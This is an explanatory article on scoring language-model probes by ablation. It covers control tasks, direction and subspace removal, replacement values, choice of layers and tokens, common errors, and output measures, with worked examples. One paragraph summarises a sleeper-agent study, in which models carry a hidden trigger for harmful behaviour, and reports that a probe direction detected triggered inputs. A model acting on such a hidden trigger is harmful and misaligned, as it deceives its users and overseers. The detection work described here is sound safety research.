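# Scoring probes by ablation: testing whether a probe captures what a language model uses

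## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement, from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers train probes to learn what information a language model holds at each stage of its computation. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce text. To test whether it does, researchers remove what the probe found while the model runs, which is called ablation, and measure how much the output changes. An ablation score rates the probe by the size of that change.

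### The residual stream and the output

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

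Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a layer as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the stream, so at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

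*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this picture in a study of toy models with at most two layers. It treats the stream as a communication channel that all the layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write to different parts of it without interfering. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it.

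After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, from which the model picks its next token. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the odds of the first token over the second grow by a factor of about 2.7. When a model must answer "True" or "False", researchers often track the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", which is positive when "True" is the more probable answer.

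### How researchers train and score a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. She collects statements with known labels, runs each through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt. She then fits a classifier of the form

ŷ = g(w·h + b)

where h is the recorded activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and g turns the result into a prediction. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. The researcher then applies the probe to statements it has not seen, and the share it labels correctly is the probe accuracy. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50%.

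The product w·h measures how far the activation extends along w. Scaled to length one, w is the probe direction, the line in activation space along which the probe detects the concept. Some researchers instead use an MLP probe, which can detect concepts that no single direction captures. Barez and colleagues advise using the simplest probe that works.

For some purposes, a probe only needs to give accurate readings. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on. The experimenters took a direction from simple question-and-answer pairs, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. That direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC (a measure of how reliably a score ranks one class above the other, where chance is 50%) above 99%. An ablation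 score concerns how the model works, and an alarm can detect trouble without explaining that.

### Why high accuracy does not show use

A probe learns from labelled data, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In *The Hittite problem*, Arora describes an extreme case, a model whose activations contain only the identity of each word. A sufficiently powerful probe could still tell nouns from other words by memorising which words are nouns. Its accuracy would then not show whether the model distinguishes nouns.

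Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language model from before the rise of transformers, and part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only get them right by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

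| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large MLP could memorise random tags nearly as well as it could learn real ones. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scored higher on accuracy because it makes word identity easier to read.

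*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language and reward pure memorisation, because a word like "love" always has the same tag in a control task but can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model, and it scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper therefore questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

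Researchers still use control tasks in adapted form. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which intermediate states of a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover a solution when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

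Even a good control task only addresses what the probe contributes. The model may not use a concept even if its activations contain it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on data that made the concept useless. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects.

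Probes could still detect tense. In one of Ravichander and colleagues' networks, a probe for tense reached 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, tense accuracy in the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and it still made little difference whether the task could use tense.

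The experimenters then built an artificial version of the task with strings of letters. The network had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity plays a part. All of these networks predate transformers. A language model trained on all kinds of text has no comparably narrow task, so it is harder to establish which of its readable concepts are by-products, but there is little reason to think it has fewer of them.

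Because the residual stream is additive, a probe can also score highly at layers where the model doesn't use the concept. If an early layer writes a concept and no later layer deletes it, a probe will find it at every subsequent layer, including those where nothing reads it any more. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe scored a perfect 1.000 at all 32 layers, but an intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, which the probe's scores alone could not have identified.

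Low accuracy is ambiguous too. Ravichander and colleagues thought that a negative probing result could be more meaningful than a positive one, but Barez and colleagues warn that low accuracy doesn't show that a concept is absent, because the probe may be too weak to find it.

### Reading and use as separate questions

Showing that a concept can be read from a model's activations takes different evidence from showing that altering it would change the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain this difference in terms of estimands, the exact quantities that would answer each question, using refusal as their example. A probe estimates decodability, which is whether knowing the activation h improves a prediction of whether the model will refuse, or p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal). This association can arise because something earlier in the model affects both the activation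 and the refusal. The effect of an intervention is a different quantity, p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), where "do" means the researcher sets the activation to a new value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run. If this differs from the ordinary rate of refusal, changing the activation changes the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested.

Published work often blurs the line between what a probe shows and what it leaves open. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the evidence behind them, and about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. A verb such as "encodes", for example, may or may not imply causation.

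In current models, a probe can read information from directions that have little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how four models represent the relation between a concept and its broader category. Linear methods could read the relation in all four, with accuracy between about 0.5 and 0.9. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B also scored relatively well on a measure of causal influence. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often reasonably readable, but the directions that carried it only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

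### What an ablation can establish

Ablating an activation means removing or overwriting part of it while the model runs, then letting the later layers continue from the altered vector. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and change every internal variable of a neural network exactly, which they cannot do with brains, economies or the weather.

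The bluntest form of ablation replaces a whole activation with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning in the model. Arora likens zero ablation to a spy who erases messages inside a foreign government. The officials may react to the missing messages, so the spy learns little about who decides what. Ablating a probe direction is narrower, because it removes only the activation's component along that direction. Amnesic probing (2021) applied this idea to linguistic concepts.

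An ablation mainly tests necessity. Something is necessary for a result if the result disappears without it, and sufficient if it can bring about the result by itself. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the car also needs spark plugs. In a house with a bell button at each door, pressing the front button is sufficient to ring the bell but not necessary, because a visitor can press the back one instead.

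Researchers test sufficiency in a language model by copying an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", the activation was sufficient for that answer in that context. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

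Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in transformers that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, and cite a case in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In such a case, ablation would reveal less than a third of what the component normally contributes. A large ablation effect is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses a component than a small effect is that it doesn't.

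Joshi and colleagues use the word "necessary" more strictly. For them, a component is necessary on a particular input only if the output would have been different without it, and an average over many prompts does not establish that. This seems easier to test in language models than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation, while no one can both treat and not treat the same patient. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed between runs, which matters when, for example, the ablation causes a backup component to switch on.

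A large effect also needs a baseline. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of separate features, to find the features most closely aligned with a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ablated several sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Ablating features that ranked high for the probe, and to which the model's output was also sensitive, flipped up to 27% of answers. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets of the same size flipped 1%. Without the random sets, we couldn't tell whether 6% was a weak effect of those particular features or the effect of ablating any set of that size.

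An ablation score thus takes four steps:

1. Fit the probe on activations with known labels.
2. Remove what it reads from the residual stream while the model runs.
3. Measure how much the output changes.
4. Compare that change with a control, such as the same ablation on random directions.

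## How a direction is removed from the residual stream

To ablate a probe direction, a researcher splits an activation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it, then subtracts some or all of the first part. The score can depend on how much she subtracts, what she puts in its place, which direction she uses, and at which layers and tokens she does this.

### Removing one direction

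As before, h is the activation and w the probe direction, scaled to length one. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The vector (w·h)w is the component of h along w, and the rest of h is at right angles to w. Subtracting a fraction α of the component gives

h′ = h − α(w·h)w

The fraction α is the ablation strength. Taking the dot product of both sides with w, and using w·w = 1, gives the new value of the quantity the probe reads:

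w·h′ = (1 − α)(w·h)

At α = 0.5 the component of h along w shrinks to half its size, and at α = 1 it disappears. Above 1 its sign is reversed. It has half its original size at α = 1.5 and its full size at α = 2, where h′ is the mirror image of h. The part of h perpendicular to w doesn't change. If w is not a unit vector, the subtracted term has to be divided by w·w to remove the right amount.

Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (3, 1), and the direction is w = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the component of h along w is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting all of this component from h leaves (1.44, −1.08). Subtracting half of it leaves (2.22, −0.04), and subtracting twice the component leaves (−0.12, −3.16). Both entries change each time because w isn't parallel to either axis.

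### Removing a subspace

Some probes read more than one direction. A linear probe that sorts activations into K classes can use up to K − 1 independent directions, and probes for more complicated structures can use dozens. If w₁ to wᵣ are directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, the part of h inside the subspace they span is

Ph = (w₁·h)w₁ + … + (wᵣ·h)wᵣ

and the ablation becomes

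h′ = h − αPh

The matrix P is called a projector, and r is the rank of the ablation. Subtracting h's component along each direction separately works only if the directions are perpendicular. Suppose a researcher removes both w = (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) from the example this way. She gets (−1.56, −1.08), but a correct removal would leave (0, 0) because the two directions together span the whole plane. The directions overlap, so she has subtracted part of h twice. Converting the probe's directions into perpendicular ones first avoids this error.

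Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) use this version of the formula in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets to predict which bracket closes next. One of their probes reads depth, the number of brackets still open. Another maps each activation to 32 numbers and reads the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. For distance, they removed subspaces of rank 2 to 64. Their larger models have 64 dimensions, so at rank 64 the ablation deletes the entire activation, regardless of the probe's directions.

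### What a linear readout loses

Suppose the model computes a logit from the activation as u·h, where u is a fixed vector called the readout. After the ablation the logit is

u·h′ = u·h − α(w·h)(u·w)

so it drops by

α(w·h)(u·w)

With u = (1, 0), the logit in the example starts at 3. Since u·w = 0.6, full removal lowers it by 2.6 × 0.6 = 1.56, to 1.44. With u = (0.8, −0.6), u·w = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the logit stays at 1.8, even though the ablation changes the activation by the same amount as in the first case.

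An ablation therefore has an effect only if the concept is active on the input, so that w·h is not zero, and the readout uses the direction, so that u·w is not zero. A probe's accuracy depends only on how w·h varies between inputs, so it carries no information about u·w. A zero effect on its own doesn't show which factor was zero. If the concept is never active on the test prompts, even a direction the model relies on heavily will look unused.

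*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of measuring how much an output relies on a direction, including deleting it, adding noise along it and shuffling its values between inputs. For a linear readout, all seven measures are proportional to u·w and differ only in the multiplier, so they agree on whether the readout uses the direction at all.

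### Why one strength is not enough

For a linear readout, the drop is also proportional to α, so one measurement is enough to calculate the drop for any α. This doesn't hold for language models because the steps after the ablation are not linear. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write out the computations of a transformer, three of which break the proportionality. Layer normalisation divides the activation by its length before attention, the MLP and the final readout use it. Attention passes its scores through a softmax, so when one earlier token gets less weight, others get more. The MLP uses a function called ReLU to set every negative value inside it to zero (many newer models use a smoother version).

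The example shows how much normalisation alone can change a logit. The last column below gives the logit for u = (1, 0) after rescaling h′ to length one.

| α | h′ | Component along w | Logit | Logit after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | (2.22, −0.04) | 1.3 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | (0.66, −2.12) | −1.3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
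| 2 | (−0.12, −3.16) | −2.6 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

The plain logit falls by 0.78 at every step, while the rescaled logit first rises, then falls slowly, then quickly. Removal also changes the rescaled logit for the readout (0.8, −0.6), even though this readout is at right angles to w. Full removal shortens the activation from 3.16 to 1.80, which raises that logit from 0.57 to 1.00. In a real residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a single direction usually accounts for a small share of the activation's length, so the distortion is much milder, though it grows with the rank of the ablation.

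With ReLU, the output follows a different curve as α increases. Suppose an MLP unit outputs u·h − 2 when this is positive and zero otherwise. With u = (1, 0), it outputs 1 on the intact activation, 0.22 at α = 0.5, and zero from α = 1 onwards. A researcher who tested only α = 2 could not tell this unit from one whose output falls steadily and reaches zero only at α = 2.

Running the ablation at several strengths, called a sweep, separates these cases. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for sweeps using an experiment on four models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that together accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed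 fact, and moved the neurons' activations along a line between their values on the two statements. On their scale, +1 is a neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the difference between the pair is gone. When the two values lie symmetrically around zero, the scale is 1 − α.

They then measured how much units in later layers contributed to the verdict at each dose. The contributions changed almost linearly between +1 and −1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two held-out doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of the 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The response levelled off beyond full reversal.

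Many of these units worked against the correct verdict in the intact model and stopped doing so as the main neurons lost their signal. One in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. The intermediate strengths show a steady response that was already there before the ablation. An experimenter who only deletes the main neurons sees later units make up for the loss, and may conclude instead that a backup has switched on. An experiment needs more than one strength to find the near-linear range. That range may be narrower elsewhere, since this experiment covers one task and shifts individual neurons, not probe directions.

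Sharma and colleagues used α = 1 for their main results and repeated the ablations at 0.5 and 1.5. At all three strengths, removing the depth or distance subspace had a negligible effect, while removing random subspaces of the same low rank did far more damage. In four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket, removing the distance subspace changed accuracy by 0.000 at every strength. These results make it unlikely that the effect vanishes only at α = 1. The test would have been stronger if it had included α = 2, which reverses the component, and if it had not relied on accuracy. The models for the harder versions closed more than 99.8% of distant bracket pairs correctly, and accuracy falls only when a wrong bracket's logit overtakes the right one's, so the ablation may have changed the logits without changing accuracy.

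### What to put in place of the removed part

Full removal sets the component along w to zero, but a researcher can set it to any number c:

h′ = h − (w·h)w + cw

The drop in a linear logit is then (w·h − c)(u·w), so the choice of c matters as much as the activation does. Setting c to zero is rarely neutral, because the probe's output then depends only on its constant term b. For some probes, this produces a confident "True" on every input.

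Mean ablation sets the component w·h to its average over a dataset instead of to zero. Suppose that average is 2 in the example. Mean ablation then moves the component from 2.6 to 2 and lowers the logit for u = (1, 0) by 0.36, whereas zero ablation lowered it by 1.56. For a second input with a component of 1.4, zero ablation lowers the logit by 0.84 and mean ablation raises it by 0.36. The effects on this second input have opposite signs, although the model and the probe are the same.

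Ahmad and colleagues' scale can measure what went wrong. If a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4, and each unit of distance from it counts as 1 on the scale. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement therefore gives a dose of −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's ordinary value. On the false statement, zero is on the same side of the midpoint as the ordinary value, so the dose is +4, which exaggerates the signal. The experimenter meant to remove the difference between true and false, but zeroing this neuron makes every statement look extremely false.

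Mean ablation sets the neuron near the midpoint on average, but the value can be far from the midpoint for a single pair. If the neuron's values are 4.1 and 3.9 and the dataset average is 4.2, the dose on the first statement is +2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Resample ablation copies the value from a random other input, so the dose depends on that input. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of the three methods, and it differs from pair to pair.

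Li and Janson describe the same problem in terms of information. An ablation can hurt the model by deleting information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also hurt the model by inserting false information, which they call "spoofing". The new value may match a different input, or it may contradict the rest of the activation and produce a state that never occurred in training. For example, suppose a classifier relies on one component to choose between two answers. If the ablation only deletes the component's information, the best the classifier can do is give each answer a probability of one half. If the ablation instead gives the component its value from the opposite case, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of one.

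*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* proposes optimal ablation, which minimizes spoofing by replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage. The method starts from the component's average and adjusts the constant by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original model's across the dataset. The paper also proves that no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. When everything after the component is linear and the error is a squared distance, the best constant is the average, which justifies mean ablation in that case.

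They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLPs and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They also tested counterfactual ablation, a method tailored to the task, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. This causes little contradiction because the rest of the sentence stays the same, but it requires a matching prompt for every input.

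| Replacement value | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other input | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, roughly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable. The two methods also ranked the components differently, and zero ablation agreed much less with the counterfactual ranking than mean ablation did. A list of the most important parts of the model would therefore depend on the replacement. These figures are for whole heads and MLPs. Replacing a single direction disturbs less of the activation, so the gaps may be smaller, but the choice of c raises the same problem.

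For a probe direction, optimal ablation means finding the best single constant c. The result depends heavily on the dataset. If every test statement is true, the best constant is the one that represents "true", and the damage will be close to zero even in a model that uses the direction for every answer. The test set therefore has to include both states of the concept, so that no single constant is right for every example.

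### Which direction to remove

A direction for a concept can come from the weights of a trained probe or from the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both. The difference of means needs no training and is the direction in which activations move, on average, when the concept changes. A probe's weights point in the direction that best tells the classes apart, which can differ a good deal from the difference of means.

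Suppose a model writes truth into both entries of a two-entry activation, adding 1 to each for a true statement and −1 to each for a false one. It also writes an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about geography, into the second entry only, as +2 or −2. There are four possible activations:

- true: (1, 3) and (1, −1)
- false: (−1, 1) and (−1, −3)

The first entry separates the classes perfectly, while the second also depends on whether the statement is about geography, so the best linear probe is (1, 0). The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference points along (1, 1). Removing the probe direction sets the first entry to zero. The second entry still averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and a new probe that reads it can label three of the four activations correctly. Removing the class-mean direction leaves (−1, 1) for every geography statement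 and (1, −1) for every other statement, whether true or false.

Fel and colleagues state the general rule in terms from neuroimaging. They call the direction in which the activation changes with the concept a pattern, v, and the best direction for reading the concept a filter. The filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of activation entries varies together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from entries that vary for other reasons, which improves the reading but means the filter no longer points along v. Removing the pattern deletes everything a linear probe could use to read the concept, which removing the filter generally doesn't do.

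Fel and colleagues also describe LEACE, a method that uses both directions. It estimates the amount of the concept with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the four-point example, this leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), so truth is gone and the geography feature is unchanged. Plain removal of (1, 1) also gets rid of truth, but it changes how the model represents geography, which could affect the output for reasons unrelated to truth.

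Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, raised the problem for probes trained by logistic regression, the most common method. When another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, the probe's direction tilts away from truth, which avoids interference from that feature. They found that class-mean directions classified true and false statements about as accurately as the regression directions and had more influence on the model's output. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that reads a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that represents it, unless both vectors have a length close to one.

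In practice the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in a Llama and a Qwen model by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion the averages over layers were 0.99 and 0.98. For honesty they were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. Even when the cosine is near 1, removing one direction can leave much of the other. The share that remains is √(1 − cosine²), which is 14% for a cosine of 0.99, 34% for 0.94 and 60% for 0.80. In Qwen, removing the regression's honesty direction would therefore leave more than half of the distance between the class means.

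The paper suggests that logistic regression may be the better choice when the classes overlap, since it is built to separate them. That is sound advice for detection, but Fel and colleagues' argument supports the opposite choice for removal, because the regression tilts most when the classes overlap.

Class means also have a weakness, because Fel and colleagues' rule assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data. If three quarters of the true statements in the example were about geography and three quarters of the false ones were not, the class means would be (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Their difference would point partly along the geography feature, so ablating it would remove some of that feature along with some of the truth feature. Balancing the dataset prevents this, for example by pairing each true statement with a false one on the same topic.

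The choice of direction also depends on what the score is for. To rate a particular probe, an experimenter has to remove the probe's own direction, even if removing the class-mean direction would erase the concept more cleanly. There is more reason to remove the class-mean direction when the goal is to find out whether the model uses the concept. The cosine between the two directions is easy to compute, and when it is low, a result for one direction is weak evidence about the other.

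### Layers and token positions

The simplest ablation removes the direction only at the layer where the researcher fitted the probe. Later layers can restore it by computing the concept again from other parts of the activation or by copying it from another token through attention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore takes a direction fitted at layer 40 of an 80-layer model and removes it at every layer. The behaviour the paper calls derailing occurred in 21 of 50 responses without ablation and in 9 of 50 with it. When the experimenters swapped the items used for fitting and testing, the count fell from 23 to 5.

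Removing a direction everywhere is a much larger intervention than removing it once. A direction that represents a concept at layer 40 may have a different function at layer 5, and the ablation disrupts both. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damages models on purpose and looks for a direction associated with each kind of damage. Removing that direction after every layer undid many of the impairments, but it also changed the undamaged models' answers in all 54 cases, so the recovery may not mean that the impairments worked through that direction. Across nine of the impairments, the average probability of the target answer fell from 0.711 to 0.001 after the removal. Removing random directions instead left it at 0.244.

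A researcher can ablate the direction both at one layer, which may miss an effect, and at every layer, which may create an artificial one. They can also check whether the model still performs well on prompts that do not involve the concept.

Choosing the layer by probe accuracy is also unreliable when several layers tie. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models to track the nesting depth of brackets and found that probes reached exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so a random detail of training decided which layer was chosen. In one architecture, the chosen layer was the third in some training runs, where ablation reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 12% to 14%, and the fourth in others, where ablation did not reduce it. Averaging these runs made the models appear to vary a lot, when only the choice of layer had varied. Jiang's rule is to take the earliest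 layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

The researcher must also choose which token positions to ablate. A probe for truth often reads the last token of the prompt. If she ablates only there, earlier tokens still carry the concept, and attention in later layers can copy it back to the last token. Ablating at all positions removes the direction from tokens on which the probe was never trained. Jiang avoided this mismatch by fitting one probe on all the labelled positions together and ablating at those same positions.

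Replacement values also need care because activations at different positions have different averages. Li and Janson first computed a separate mean for each position, but only a few prompts were long enough to reach the last positions. At the very end of the longest prompt, the mean was that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with the mean removed nothing. To fix this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also left the first position unchanged. It holds the same starting token in every prompt, so it carries no information about the input, and attention heads may rely on it when no other token is relevant.

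### Two technical errors

Jiang describes two mistakes that produce a believable number without measuring what the researcher intended. One is to train the probe on one set of activations and edit another, which is easy to do with some model software. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that also adds each layer's output to a running stream, returns that output and the earlier stream as two separate objects. A researcher who saves only the stream gets the activation from one layer too early. The difference was 31% of the activation's size in the middle of the model and more than 90% at either end. For Pythia, a family of transformers, the standard option for saving activations applies the final normalisation to the last entry, but an ablation at that layer edits the vector before normalisation.

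Neither case produces an error message. The researcher removes a direction that was fitted to different numbers from the ones being edited, sees little effect, and may conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Jiang had to leave out one of his comparisons, at the last layer of a Pythia model, for this reason. His remedy is to define the activation once, as the stream straight after a layer and before any final normalisation, and to use the same code to read and edit it.

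The other mistake comes from standardisation. Before training a probe, researchers often subtract the mean μ of each entry and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that all entries vary by the same amount. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this for its logistic regression. The weights then apply to the standardised activation z, not to the residual stream. Since each entry of z is (h − μ)/σ,

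w_z·z = (w_z/σ)·h + constant

where the division is entry by entry. The direction to remove from the residual stream is therefore w_z/σ, scaled to length one. Removing w_z itself would remove something the probe does not read.

The conversion is correct, but it can give a direction along which activations barely vary. Suppose the standard deviations of two entries are 5 and 0.1, and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). Dividing each weight by its entry's standard deviation gives (0.12, 8), or about (0.015, 1) after scaling. The probe used both entries, but the direction now points almost entirely along the one that barely varies. Ablating it changes the activation very little, so the output will hardly change whether or not the model uses the concept.

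Jiang checks for this by comparing how much the activations vary along the probe direction and along random directions at the same layer. In most of his experiments, the probe direction had tens of times the variance of a random one. The exception was a pretrained Mamba model on parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, where the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing a larger subspace at the same layer eliminated most of its performance, so the small drop was not clear evidence that the model did not need the concept. Jiang now disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem by training their probes on activations they had not standardised.

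## Turning the effect of an ablation into a number

An ablated model still produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which can hold more than 100,000 tokens. To score a probe, a researcher has to reduce the changes in all these logits to one number, and her choice of measure determines which changes count. To judge whether that number is large, she needs to compare it with the number she gets when she applies the same operation along directions unrelated to the concept.

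### Measuring the change in the output

Suppose a model chooses between "True", "False" and a third token, with logits of 3, 1 and 0. "True" then has a probability of 0.84. The table shows four things an ablation might do to these logits and how the common measures change.

| Effect of the ablation | Change in logit of "True" | Change in "True" minus "False" | Change in log-probability of "True" | KL divergence | Answer |
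|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every logit by 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "True" |
| Lowers "True" by 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.43 | 0.20 | "True" |
| Raises "False" by 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.82 | 0.54 | "False" |
| Raises the third token by 3.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.71 | third token |

The change in a single logit is the simplest measure, but it also registers shifts that alter no probability, as in the first row.

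The difference between two logits solves this, because anything that moves both equally cancels out. Apart from normalisation, the difference is also a linear function of the final residual stream. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. However, it doesn't account for any other token, so in the last row it stays at 2 even though the model gives a different answer. It also shrinks when an ablation simply breaks the model, since a model that gives all tokens the same logit has a difference of zero.

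The log-probability of the right answer depends on the logits of all the tokens. A drop of 0.69 halves the probability. This measure changes very little when the right answer's probability is close to 1. For example, with two possible answers, cutting the right answer's lead from 10 logits to 5 lowers its log-probability by less than 0.01. The measure also gives nearly the same value in the last two rows, where different tokens overtake "True".

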